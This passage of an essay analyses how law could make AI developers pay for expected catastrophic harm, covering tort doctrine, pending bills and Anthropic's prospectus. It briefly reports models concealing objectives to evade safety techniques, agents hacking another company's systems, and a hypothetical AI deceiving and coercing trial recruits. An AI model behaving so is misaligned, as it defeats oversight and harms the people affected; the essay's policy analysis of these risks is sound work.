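Expected harm can give absurd results when someone multiplies a tiny probability by a large enough loss. Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with a story called "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until even a one in a quadrillion chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. A critic could use the same reasoning against a company that sells a harmless scheduling program. If the program had a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing the births of 10^16 future people, the company would be responsible for 10,000 expected deaths.

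One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. People do this most of the time, but a developer could then keep each change to a model just under the cut-off and report no risk, even if the combined risk was large. Applying the cut-off to everything a company does in a year would help, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

Another reply is that remote possibilities cancel out. The scheduling program, for example, might also have a 1 in a trillion chance of saving everyone. This reply is reasonable where nobody has evidence either way, as in the mugger case, where some other benefactor might just as well reward the victim. It doesn't help a company whose model gives laboratory instructions to strangers, because the evidence in that case points towards harm.

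Counting only people alive today solves much of the problem. The scheduling program's 1 in a trillion chance of killing all 8 billion of them then amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. The probability would have to be at least 1 in 8 million for expected deaths to reach 1,000.

People worried about AI usually reply that the probability isn't tiny. Freitas-Groff argues this using comparisons with past events, which suggest a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Even the lowest figure gives 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. He describes the exercise as rough, and the result depends on which past events seem similar to AI. But it shows that someone can worry about the industry without relying on anything like the mugger's argument. A single release by one company is a harder case, because its contribution to the risk might be one in a billion.

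Tiny probabilities also deserve distrust when they are reassuring. Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in 2010 that when an argument gives a very small probability, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much larger. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning about his precautions is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 10 million, which is still low but about 3,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate. A developer that reports a one in a billion risk is claiming to be nearly certain that its analysis has no serious errors, and no developer has a record that justifies such certainty.

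### Who should bear the uncertainty

If nobody can establish the true probability, a rule has to say who loses as a result. Two schemes for nuclear workers with cancer answer this differently. Doctors can't tell whether radiation caused a particular tumour, since the same cancers occur without it. They can estimate how much a worker's dose raised his risk. If radiation added a fraction *R* to his ordinary risk, the probability that it caused his cancer is

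$$PC = \frac{R}{1 + R}$$

Suppose the best estimate of *R* for one worker is 0.4. The probability of causation is then 0.4/1.4, or 29%. But the dose and its effect are both uncertain. If there is a 1% chance that *R* is above 1.5, the upper 99% limit on the probability of causation is 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

An ordinary civil court would compensate the worker only if radiation was more likely than not to have caused the disease. That standard is not met, so the worker would get nothing.

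The American scheme, which Congress created in 2000 for people who had worked on nuclear weapons, compares the upper 99% limit with 50%, so a claim fails only if the government can be almost sure that radiation probably wasn't the cause. At 60%, the worker receives the full lump sum of $150,000 plus his medical costs.

The British scheme, which nuclear employers and trade unions set up in 1982, bases its payments on the probability of causation. A worker gets the full award at 50% or more, three-quarters of it from 40%, half from 30% and a quarter from 20%. With the same best estimate of 29%, this worker would get a quarter of the award.

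Among 100 such workers, radiation would have caused about 29 of the cancers. The American scheme would pay 100 full awards, the British scheme the equivalent of 25, and the civil court none. The British total is by far the closest to the harm done, so proportional payment is the better model for anyone who wants a company to pay for its expected harm and no more. The American scheme deliberately overpays, on the grounds that the government exposed the workers, often in secret, and kept the records, so it should bear the cost of uncertainty about what caused their cancers.

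The two rules also respond differently to new evidence. If better research left the best estimate at 29% but lowered the upper limit from 60% to 45%, the American worker would get nothing, while the British worker would still get his quarter payment. Uncertainty makes the payer more likely to owe compensation under the American rule, which gives the payer a reason to reduce it. When records are too poor to estimate doses, the US government can place a group of workers in a special category and pay those with listed cancers without any calculation.

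A regulator could treat AI developers the same way. Suppose the law allows a release only if its added risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. A developer's best estimate is 1 in 100,000, but its upper limit is 1 in 1,000. The release would pass on the best estimate and fail on the upper limit, but better tests could lower that limit enough to pass. A developer that hadn't tested for a danger would have to accept a pessimistic default estimate. That seems fair, because the developer controls the model and most of the evidence about it.

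The obstacle is setting the upper limit. Radiation scientists base theirs on decades of health records from people with known doses, including survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. For AI, a 99% limit would have to come from expert opinion, and would depend mostly on which experts were consulted. A regulator would do better to use a cruder standard that is openly a convention, such as the second-highest estimate from a panel of ten whose members the developer didn't choose. In deciding how strict to be, the regulator would also have to consider that a pessimistic default can do harm, because blocking a safe model could deprive people of a useful medicine, whereas an unnecessary radiation payment still goes to a sick person.

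### Holding developers to their own numbers

Some of the highest estimates, such as Dario Amodei's 10% to 25%, come from people who run frontier developers. These estimates could be read as a sort of admission and used against the companies, because their leaders know more about the technology than outsiders do and have a commercial interest in playing down its dangers.

When Fouchier first described his altered virus in public, he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By 2015 he was arguing that it would probably spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked what new data explained the change, and they were right to ask, since a lower estimate should come with new evidence. They also pointed out that his new position weakened his case for the experiments. He had justified them as a way to predict which natural viruses might start a pandemic, and if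 ferret viruses were a bad guide to human ones, the experiments were less useful as well as less dangerous. A developer invites the same challenge if it tells investors that its models will soon transform the economy and tells a regulator that they are too weak to help a terrorist.

There are good reasons not to use a chief executive's estimate in the formula for expected harm. Amodei's estimate covers the whole industry and more outcomes than mass death, so it has the same limitations as the surveys. A chief executive might also exaggerate the risk to make the product sound powerful or to encourage regulation that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

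Charging companies according to their leaders' risk estimates would also stop leaders from giving those estimates. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, but the head of one says the risk is 20% and the head of the other says it is 0.1%. The first company would owe 200 times as much as the second for the same conduct, so the companies that took the danger least seriously would pay the least. Lawyers would soon stop both leaders from giving any number and discourage their engineers from writing one down. The public would then lose one of its few sources of inside information.

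Laboratories already have this problem with accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande found that many institutions were reluctant to share information about their accidents, partly because reporting more of them could make an institution look unsafe. They contrast this with American aviation. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, a few weeks after a United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached the rest of the industry. The government then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame, and by the 2010s the accident rate had fallen to about a third of its level in the early 1970s. Aircraft also improved during those decades, so the decline wasn't due to the reporting system alone.

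A fairer arrangement would charge every developer based on the same independent estimate and let each lower its own figure by providing evidence. Companies would then save no money by staying silent. Leaders' statements would still count as evidence of what those leaders knew. A company whose head has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen one. This would discourage candour somewhat, but much less than charging companies in proportion to their leaders' estimates would. A regulator could reduce the effect further by collecting staff forecasts in confidence and publishing only the range.

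### Claims that survive disagreement

Some conclusions hold whatever the probability of catastrophe is. If developer A accounts for twice as much of the risk as developer B, A's expected harm is twice B's whether the total risk is 0.1% or 20%, because the unknown probability multiplies both. The assessment of virus research used the same reasoning to compare altered viruses with natural ones.

Such rankings fail if the developers contribute to different dangers. Suppose A is responsible for 30% of the pandemic risk and 10% of the risk from loss of control, and B for the reverse. Which developer does more expected harm then depends on which danger is larger, and people disagree about that. Rankings can also change with the scale of the comparison. Fouchier argued that the next flu pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, which had produced one about every 30 years, or roughly 3% a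 year. Even his critics' highest estimate for a single laboratory, 0.1% a year, is much lower. But Rozell cites a count of at least 42 laboratories working with potential pandemic pathogens of various kinds. If all of them carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated for flu, the total would be between about 0.4% and 4% a year, which could exceed the natural risk.

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on which way of doing the same thing is safer. Rozell recommends looking for experiments that avoid the hazard, such as using a weaker virus, instead of adding precautions around a dangerous one. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led another of the ferret experiments, agreed that some of the research could be done this way. A scientist who believes Fouchier's estimate of the risk and one who believes Lipsitch's can both prefer the weaker virus if it would answer the same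 question. People who disagree about the danger of an AI model by a factor of a thousand can likewise agree that it should refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, provided that the refusals do little to hinder legitimate users.

People will agree on a lower bound only if they accept the evidence for it. All five experts in the earlier example put the risk of extinction at 0.1% or more, so they agree on at least 8 million expected deaths. A sixth expert who put the risk at one in a billion would end that agreement. Fouchier disputed Lipsitch and Inglesby's minimum of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. A minimum is harder to dispute if it rests on documented events or on a calculation whose inputs the developer has accepted.

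Regulators can often make a decision by knowing only whether a risk exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, all five experts agree that AI exceeds it, and the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.1% or 20%. If the limit were 2%, three experts would put AI within it and two would put AI above it, so the regulator would have to decide whom to believe. An analyst can report which limits all the experts think AI exceeds, which limits none of them think it exceeds, and which limits they disagree about.

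## What the law can charge a developer with today

Civil courts seldom have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because people can usually sue only after they have suffered harm. No court has decided a claim over an AI catastrophe, so lawyers reason from older cases about fertiliser bombs, asbestos and gas leaks.

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey for the research organisation RAND, concludes that American tort law, under which injured people claim compensation, already exposes careless developers to considerable liability. The report is much less certain about harm that a user does with a model, and suggests that states might treat it very differently from one another.

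Later cases have not removed that uncertainty. In December 2025 the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) reported that no court had yet decided liability in the litigation over AI chatbots. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that suits over defamation and wrongful death were under way by June 2026 and that one had settled. A settlement gives other courts no ruling to follow.

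### Negligence

Suppose a terrorist uses a company's model to make a pathogen, 10,000 people die, and their families sue the developer for negligence. The families should be able to show fairly easily that the developer owed the victims a duty of care, because American courts generally hold that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury must take reasonable care towards the people at risk, including strangers.

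People who lose only money have a much weaker claim. After a huge gas leak began near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage. If a cyberattack stopped card payments for a week, shops could lose billions of dollars, and the developer might likewise owe them nothing.

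To decide whether the developer was careless, a court might apply the cost-benefit test of negligence to a precaution that the company left out. Suppose a filter would have cost $20 million and cut the chance of the attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the filter's expected benefit was

$$10{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right) \times \$10\text{ million} = \$9\text{ million}$$

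and the developer was entitled to leave it out. If such an attack could have been expected to kill 100,000 people, the benefit was $90 million and leaving it out was careless. The inputs are as disputed as any others about AI, and a jury that has just heard about 10,000 deaths is unlikely to believe that the chance was 1 in 10,000.

The developer might answer that none of its rivals used such a filter. The American judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, in a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners had equipped their boats with working radios, which would have picked up the forecast, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer that lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's would therefore have some evidence that it behaved reasonably, but not a complete defence.

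The families could lose on causation even if the developer was careless. They would have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. Suppose the terrorist had a 30% chance of succeeding alone and a 50% chance with the model's help. Given that he succeeded, the probability of causation, calculated as it was for the nuclear workers with cancer, is 20/50, or 40%, and the families get nothing. If his chance alone was 20%, the probability of causation is 60% and they recover in full. On statistics alone, a model has to more than double an attacker's chances before its developer owes anything. Records of what the terrorist asked the model, and where he had been stuck, could change the result in a particular case.

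A developer can argue that the attacker would have got the same instructions from a rival's model, but this argument is weaker in court than in a leave-one-out calculation. Judges don't excuse a poisoner because someone else was ready to kill the victim. They might still accept that instructions available everywhere made no difference to the attack.

### When a criminal does the harm

The developer's best defence would probably be that a terrorist, not the company, killed these people. Courts have accepted this defence from the makers of ordinary products. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected claims against companies that made ammonium nitrate fertiliser, the main ingredient of the bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The court held that the bombers' crime broke the chain of causation because the manufacturers couldn't have foreseen it.

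The lawsuit over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had a different result. Eight years before the attack, security staff at the Port Authority, the public body that owned the buildings, had warned that someone could drive a bomb into the underground car park, but the Port Authority kept it open to the public. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority 68% at fault and the bombers 32%. New York's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011, but only because it considered the security of the buildings a government function, which gave the Port Authority an immunity that a private company would not have.

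Those percentages also show that a party's share of legal fault can differ greatly from its causal share. When a risk required a terrorist group and at least one of three developers, the group's Shapley value was three-quarters of the risk. The New York jury assigned the bombers less than a third of the fault because jurors were judging how badly the Port Authority had failed people it was supposed to protect.

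A frontier developer is more like the Port Authority than the fertiliser makers, because it tests its models for the misuse in question. If its staff had reported that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer could hardly call an attack made with the model's help unforeseeable. This might tempt a company to test less, but a company that never looked for an obvious danger would also find it hard to convince a jury that it had been careful.

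A case in Florida may test how much a chatbot must contribute to a crime before its developer can be charged. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that state prosecutors are investigating whether ChatGPT helped a student accused of shooting two people dead at Florida State University. According to the state's attorney general, ChatGPT answered his questions about where he could find the most students and what type of gun to use. Each answer might be innocuous on its own, but the conversation as a whole could amount to a warning of an attack.

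Companies that sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, also try to pass responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one major provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can settle which of the two companies pays, but it doesn't bind people harmed by the agent who never agreed to it.

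### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability lets victims sue over a defective product, in principle without proving carelessness. American courts once doubted whether software counted as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

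Many states require plaintiffs who claim a design defect to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The victims of the pathogen would need to identify a feasible change, such as better training to refuse harmful requests, and show that it would have stopped the terrorist. That is close to proving negligence, and the developer would hold nearly all the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls the need to prove a defect a significant hurdle.

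A company that carries out an abnormally dangerous activity is liable without proof of carelessness or a defect. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the leading modern definition, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

Training frontier models might qualify, because very few companies do it and nobody knows how to make the result reliably safe, but chatting with a finished model would not, because hundreds of millions of people do that. Courts have also refused to apply the rule to gun makers, reasoning that selling something dangerous differs from carrying on a dangerous activity. The rule therefore fits loss of control during a company's own research better than misuse by a customer.

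Judges would probably hesitate to apply the rule even then. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a company whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that ordinary care would have prevented the leak, so the law of negligence was enough. A developer could make the same argument, but only by claiming that careful companies can control their models, which would make it harder to explain why its own model escaped.

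### Risk without injury

All these claims arise only after someone has been hurt. The man who fired a revolver at a sleeping woman could be prosecuted, but she would struggle to win damages from him, because the bullet never touched her and the civil wrong of assault requires the victim to have expected an attack at the time.

In 1997, the US Supreme Court decided the case of Michael Buckley, who had breathed asbestos dust while working on pipes for a railway in New York. He was healthy, but his experts testified that the exposure had raised his risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease by 1 to 5 percentage points, an expected harm of 0.01 to 0.05 deaths. The Court refused him both damages for his distress and a lump sum for future medical checks. It feared that many claims from healthy people would use up money that the sick would need.

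The Court reached a similar conclusion in *TransUnion*, a 2021 case about a credit agency that had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. It allowed damages for the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to businesses. The other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court, because the risk that someone would later see the mistake was not a concrete enough injury.

Applied to AI, these decisions mean that a developer that exposes 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, or 8,000 expected deaths, owes none of them damages. This is defensible, because processing billions of tiny claims would cost far more than the claimants would receive, and paying them now would leave less for actual victims later. But it also lets a company impose an enormous expected harm and pay nothing if the catastrophe never happens.

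Some exceptions cover the cost of dealing with a risk. A few American states make polluters pay for medical checks on people they have exposed to poison, even before anyone falls ill. Courts can also order a defendant to stop, but a claimant normally has to show that serious harm is imminent. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century would have trouble showing that any particular release posed an imminent threat. To address this gap, some scholars propose punitive damages for near misses.

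### The limit that bankruptcy sets

Winning a lawsuit doesn't guarantee payment. A company can pay only what it has, and its shareholders normally can't lose more than their investment. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982 because of the claims against it. Since the mid-1990s, the trust that took over its liabilities has paid victims about a tenth or less of what their claims were worth.

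Anthropic's finances give a sense of the limit for AI. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At $10 million per death, that $131.7 billion would compensate the families of about 13,000 people. Suppose, for illustration, that a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected harm and the most that the company could expect to pay out of those funds would be

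$$\frac{\$10\text{ trillion}}{1{,}000} = \$10\text{ billion} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\$131.7\text{ billion}}{1{,}000} \approx \$132\text{ million}$$

so liability would cover 1.3% of the harm. Investors expect to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, but nobody would pay that for a company whose model had just killed a million people.

Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Mowshowitz cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. If a catastrophe killed 50,000 people, their families claimed $500 billion, and the cloud suppliers claimed the full $450 billion, dividing the same funds in proportion to the claims would give the families about $69 billion, or 14% of their losses. The suppliers' claims would be smaller if they could rent the computers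 to someone else.

Nobody could sue a company after human extinction, so the prospect of paying compensation gives companies the least reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Legislators have tried to regulate them before any harm occurs.

### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company that breaks these rules can be fined even if nobody is hurt. Only the attorney general can seek the fine. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which equals about 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, based on its $35 billion in the year to September 2026.

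New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version its legislature first passed in 2025 defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments brought the act close to California's law. The amended act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state lets victims sue over violations of these duties. But a developer's published plan can help victims in a negligence case, because a jury can compare what the company promised with what it did.

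Congress had many proposals to consider but had passed no federal AI law when it recessed before the November 2026 elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

| Proposal | Effect on a developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability in federal law | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Blackburn draft | Negligence and strict liability, shared with deployers | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
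| FRONTIER Act | Government can suspend a dangerous model | Introduced in the House, summer 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties | House draft, October 2026 |
| AEGIS Act | Testing and audits; a judge can block a model | Anthropic's private draft, under revision |

The AEGIS Act is a draft bill that Anthropic sent to some congressional offices and became public on 16 October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would review each large developer and report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping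 control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

That test sets the size of the harm but not its probability, and it depends heavily on the meaning of "near-term". A 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction within a decade amounts to 8 million expected deaths, yet a judge might not consider it imminent. Under the rival FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could suspend a model on its own written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", as CFO Dive reports, so it wouldn't first have to persuade a judge.

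Anthropic promised to revise the AEGIS draft after safety campaigners reacted angrily, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). They have a point, since the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Only months earlier, the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft pretty reasonable and more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

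The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave tort law alone, according to Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, whose statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Victims could therefore still bring the negligence and product claims described above.

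### Bills that would make suing easier

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), in the U.S. Senate. The bill would settle in law that AI is a product and would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue over a careless design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

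According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would let a court find a design "manifestly unreasonable" without proof that a better one existed, and infer a defect from the circumstances. Both provisions would help the victims of the pathogen sue over a model whose own engineers can't explain why it gave the instructions. But the bill doesn't define "manifestly unreasonable", so courts would have to settle its meaning through years of litigation.

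Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill contains the same phrase. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) explains that the bill would make developers and deployers jointly liable for harms to which both contributed. Victims could then collect from whichever company still had money. The bill would also cancel contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability.

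The CLAIM Act, from the House Democrat Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are the right group to help, because most victims of a catastrophe would never have used the model. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a state bill that would make chatbot providers liable for any injury to a user, however careful they had been. This strict liability would not extend to third parties, so a user who made a pathogen could in theory sue over his own infection, but the strangers he infected could not rely on the same rule. In October 2026 one committee of the state Assembly approved the bill and another took it up.

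Hawley's second bill, introduced with the Democrat Chris Murphy, responds to AI agents that have broken into other organisations' computers. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. When an agent hacks, there may be no criminal user to blame. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems, mainly through a model that OpenAI used only internally.

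The Future of Life Institute has turned its call for strict liability into a model bill, which goes further than any of these. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would have states treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity when it causes a catastrophe. A developer couldn't argue that the model had acted on its own. Families in the pathogen case would no longer need to prove carelessness or a defect, but would still have to prove causation, and the developer could still run out of money.

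### Illinois and the argument over a shield

Illinois legislators considered a bill, SB 3444, that would do the reverse. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had published detailed safety and transparency plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists the harms covered, including at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the pathogen case, if the developer had published these plans, the families could not recover damages by proving only that it had been careless.

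OpenAI supported the bill as a step towards consistent rules across states and eventually nationwide. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and testified for a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Both bills needed a vote in the full state Senate by 15 May 2026.

There is a good case for shielding developers from ordinary negligence claims. A jury that meets after a disaster sees the one danger that came true, not the hundreds that the company prevented, and may call a reasonable decision careless. Victims' lawyers can also use a developer's published plans against it, which gives it a reason to keep them vague. A shield could make it more candid. And since bankruptcy limits what victims can collect after a very large catastrophe, the state might do well to give up some of that uncertain compensation in exchange for precautions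 beforehand.

SB 3444 requires very little of developers in return for protection from liability. A company's published plan can be detailed but inadequate, and nobody has to approve it. Once protected, the company has less reason to take any precaution the plan leaves out. Because the protection starts at 100 deaths, a careless developer whose model killed 99 people could owe $990 million, at $10 million per death, while one whose model killed 100 would owe nothing.

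Experience with the internet also counts against a broad liability shield. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy acknowledge that many people credit it with making the modern internet possible, but argue that it also let platforms spread disinformation and harm children. Courts have only recently begun to find ways around it. A shield for AI could be just as hard to remove once an industry had come to rely on it.

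A liability shield would be easier to defend if companies had to meet independently audited safety standards to get it. Even then, a complete exemption seems unnecessary. American courts already treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, and a legislature could go further by having courts presume that a compliant company took reasonable care unless victims showed otherwise. This would protect careful companies from being judged in hindsight while still letting victims' families sue a company that had ignored an obvious danger.

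### Europe's new product law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim from the manufacturer for death, injury, psychological illness or damage to private property caused by a defect, without proving carelessness. Member states can no longer cap the manufacturer's total liability.

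The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that someone else's act also contributed to the harm.

Families in the pathogen case would still find it hard to show that the model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how others can reasonably be expected to use it. A developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to be safe in a terrorist's hands. In most member states, it could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be difficult to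 make if the company's own tests had found the danger, but it might well succeed after an unforeseen loss of control.

The directive gives businesses no claim, so a company ruined by a cyberattack would have to rely on national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims by having courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the separate rules of 27 countries still govern claims based on fault.

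### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus (S-1) on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that the company could be sued over harm its models cause, and that it may be unable to insure itself adequately. Anthropic adds that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the losses from a catastrophe.

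These warnings are weaker admissions than they appear. American securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important, so its lawyers have a strong incentive to list too much. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Anthropic's is still exceptionally long. Boston 25 News counts only 38 pages of risk factors in the prospectus of its rival SpaceX.

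A warning that something "could" happen also gives no probability. It isn't an admission that Anthropic has been careless, that its models are defective, or that they would cause any particular disaster. Victims would have to prove all that separately.

Anthropic's prospectus, like a chief executive's public estimate of the risk, would be most useful as evidence of foreseeability, because it names weapons, cyberattacks and models that resist shutdown. Some passages are more specific and so more useful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's statement that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company says its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline" as a result. If Anthropic released a model and that weakness led to a disaster, lawyers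 could argue that the company had known its tests were unreliable.

That argument would matter even under a law like SB 3444, because the law would not shield a developer that was reckless. To prove recklessness, victims would need evidence that the company knew of a serious danger in a particular model and ignored a precaution it could easily have taken. Knowing that AI is dangerous in general would not be enough, since that would make every frontier developer reckless. Internal test results are more likely than a prospectus to provide the necessary evidence.

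Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's IPO filing plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most failures of control as ordinary business problems. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to anyone but investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. This is a fairer criticism of the law than of Anthropic. Securities law protects investors, who can decline to buy the shares and can lose no more than they paid. No American law yet requires a developer to give the public a comparable estimate of what the public could lose.

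## Making developers pay for expected harm

Under current law, a developer doesn't pay for the risk of a catastrophe unless it happens, and couldn't cover the damages from a very large one. Legislators could change this by charging developers when something smaller goes wrong, or in advance through insurance, fees or taxes.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court can order on top of compensation. Suppose an AI system causes a harm small enough for its developer to compensate, but in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. The court would add a sum for the catastrophe the developer risked.

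For illustration, suppose that releasing a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is

$$10\text{ million} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \$10\text{ million} = 100 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$1\text{ billion}$$

If the catastrophe happened, the damages would be $100 trillion, which nobody could pay. Suppose the release also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss. If the court orders $10 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the developer's expected payment is 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion, the same as the expected harm. A filter that halved the chance of catastrophe would halve the punitive damages, saving the developer $500 million on average. The developer should therefore be willing to pay up to $500 million for the filter.

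Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to each victim:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

*N* is the expected harm from outcomes too large to compensate, here $1 billion. *C_P* is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. The last fraction depends on how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophe, and is taken as 1 for now. If the near miss does $10 million of harm, *C_T* is 10% of that, or $1 million. The victims' $10 million in compensation is ten times *C_T*, so their punitive damages are ten times *N*, or $10 billion.

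Weil defines *C_T* as expected harm but later treats it as the harm the system actually did. On the second reading, *C_T* would be $10 million and the punitive damages only $1 billion. The developer's expected payment would then be $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

The example in Weil (2024), *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, has the same problem. A company tells an AI system to recruit people for a trial of a risky drug, and the system deceives and coerces them into joining. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is $2 billion in expected harm, so the court awards each victim $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is right only if a near miss was certain. If the chance of a near miss was 10%, each victim should get $200 million.

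### Which small harms count most

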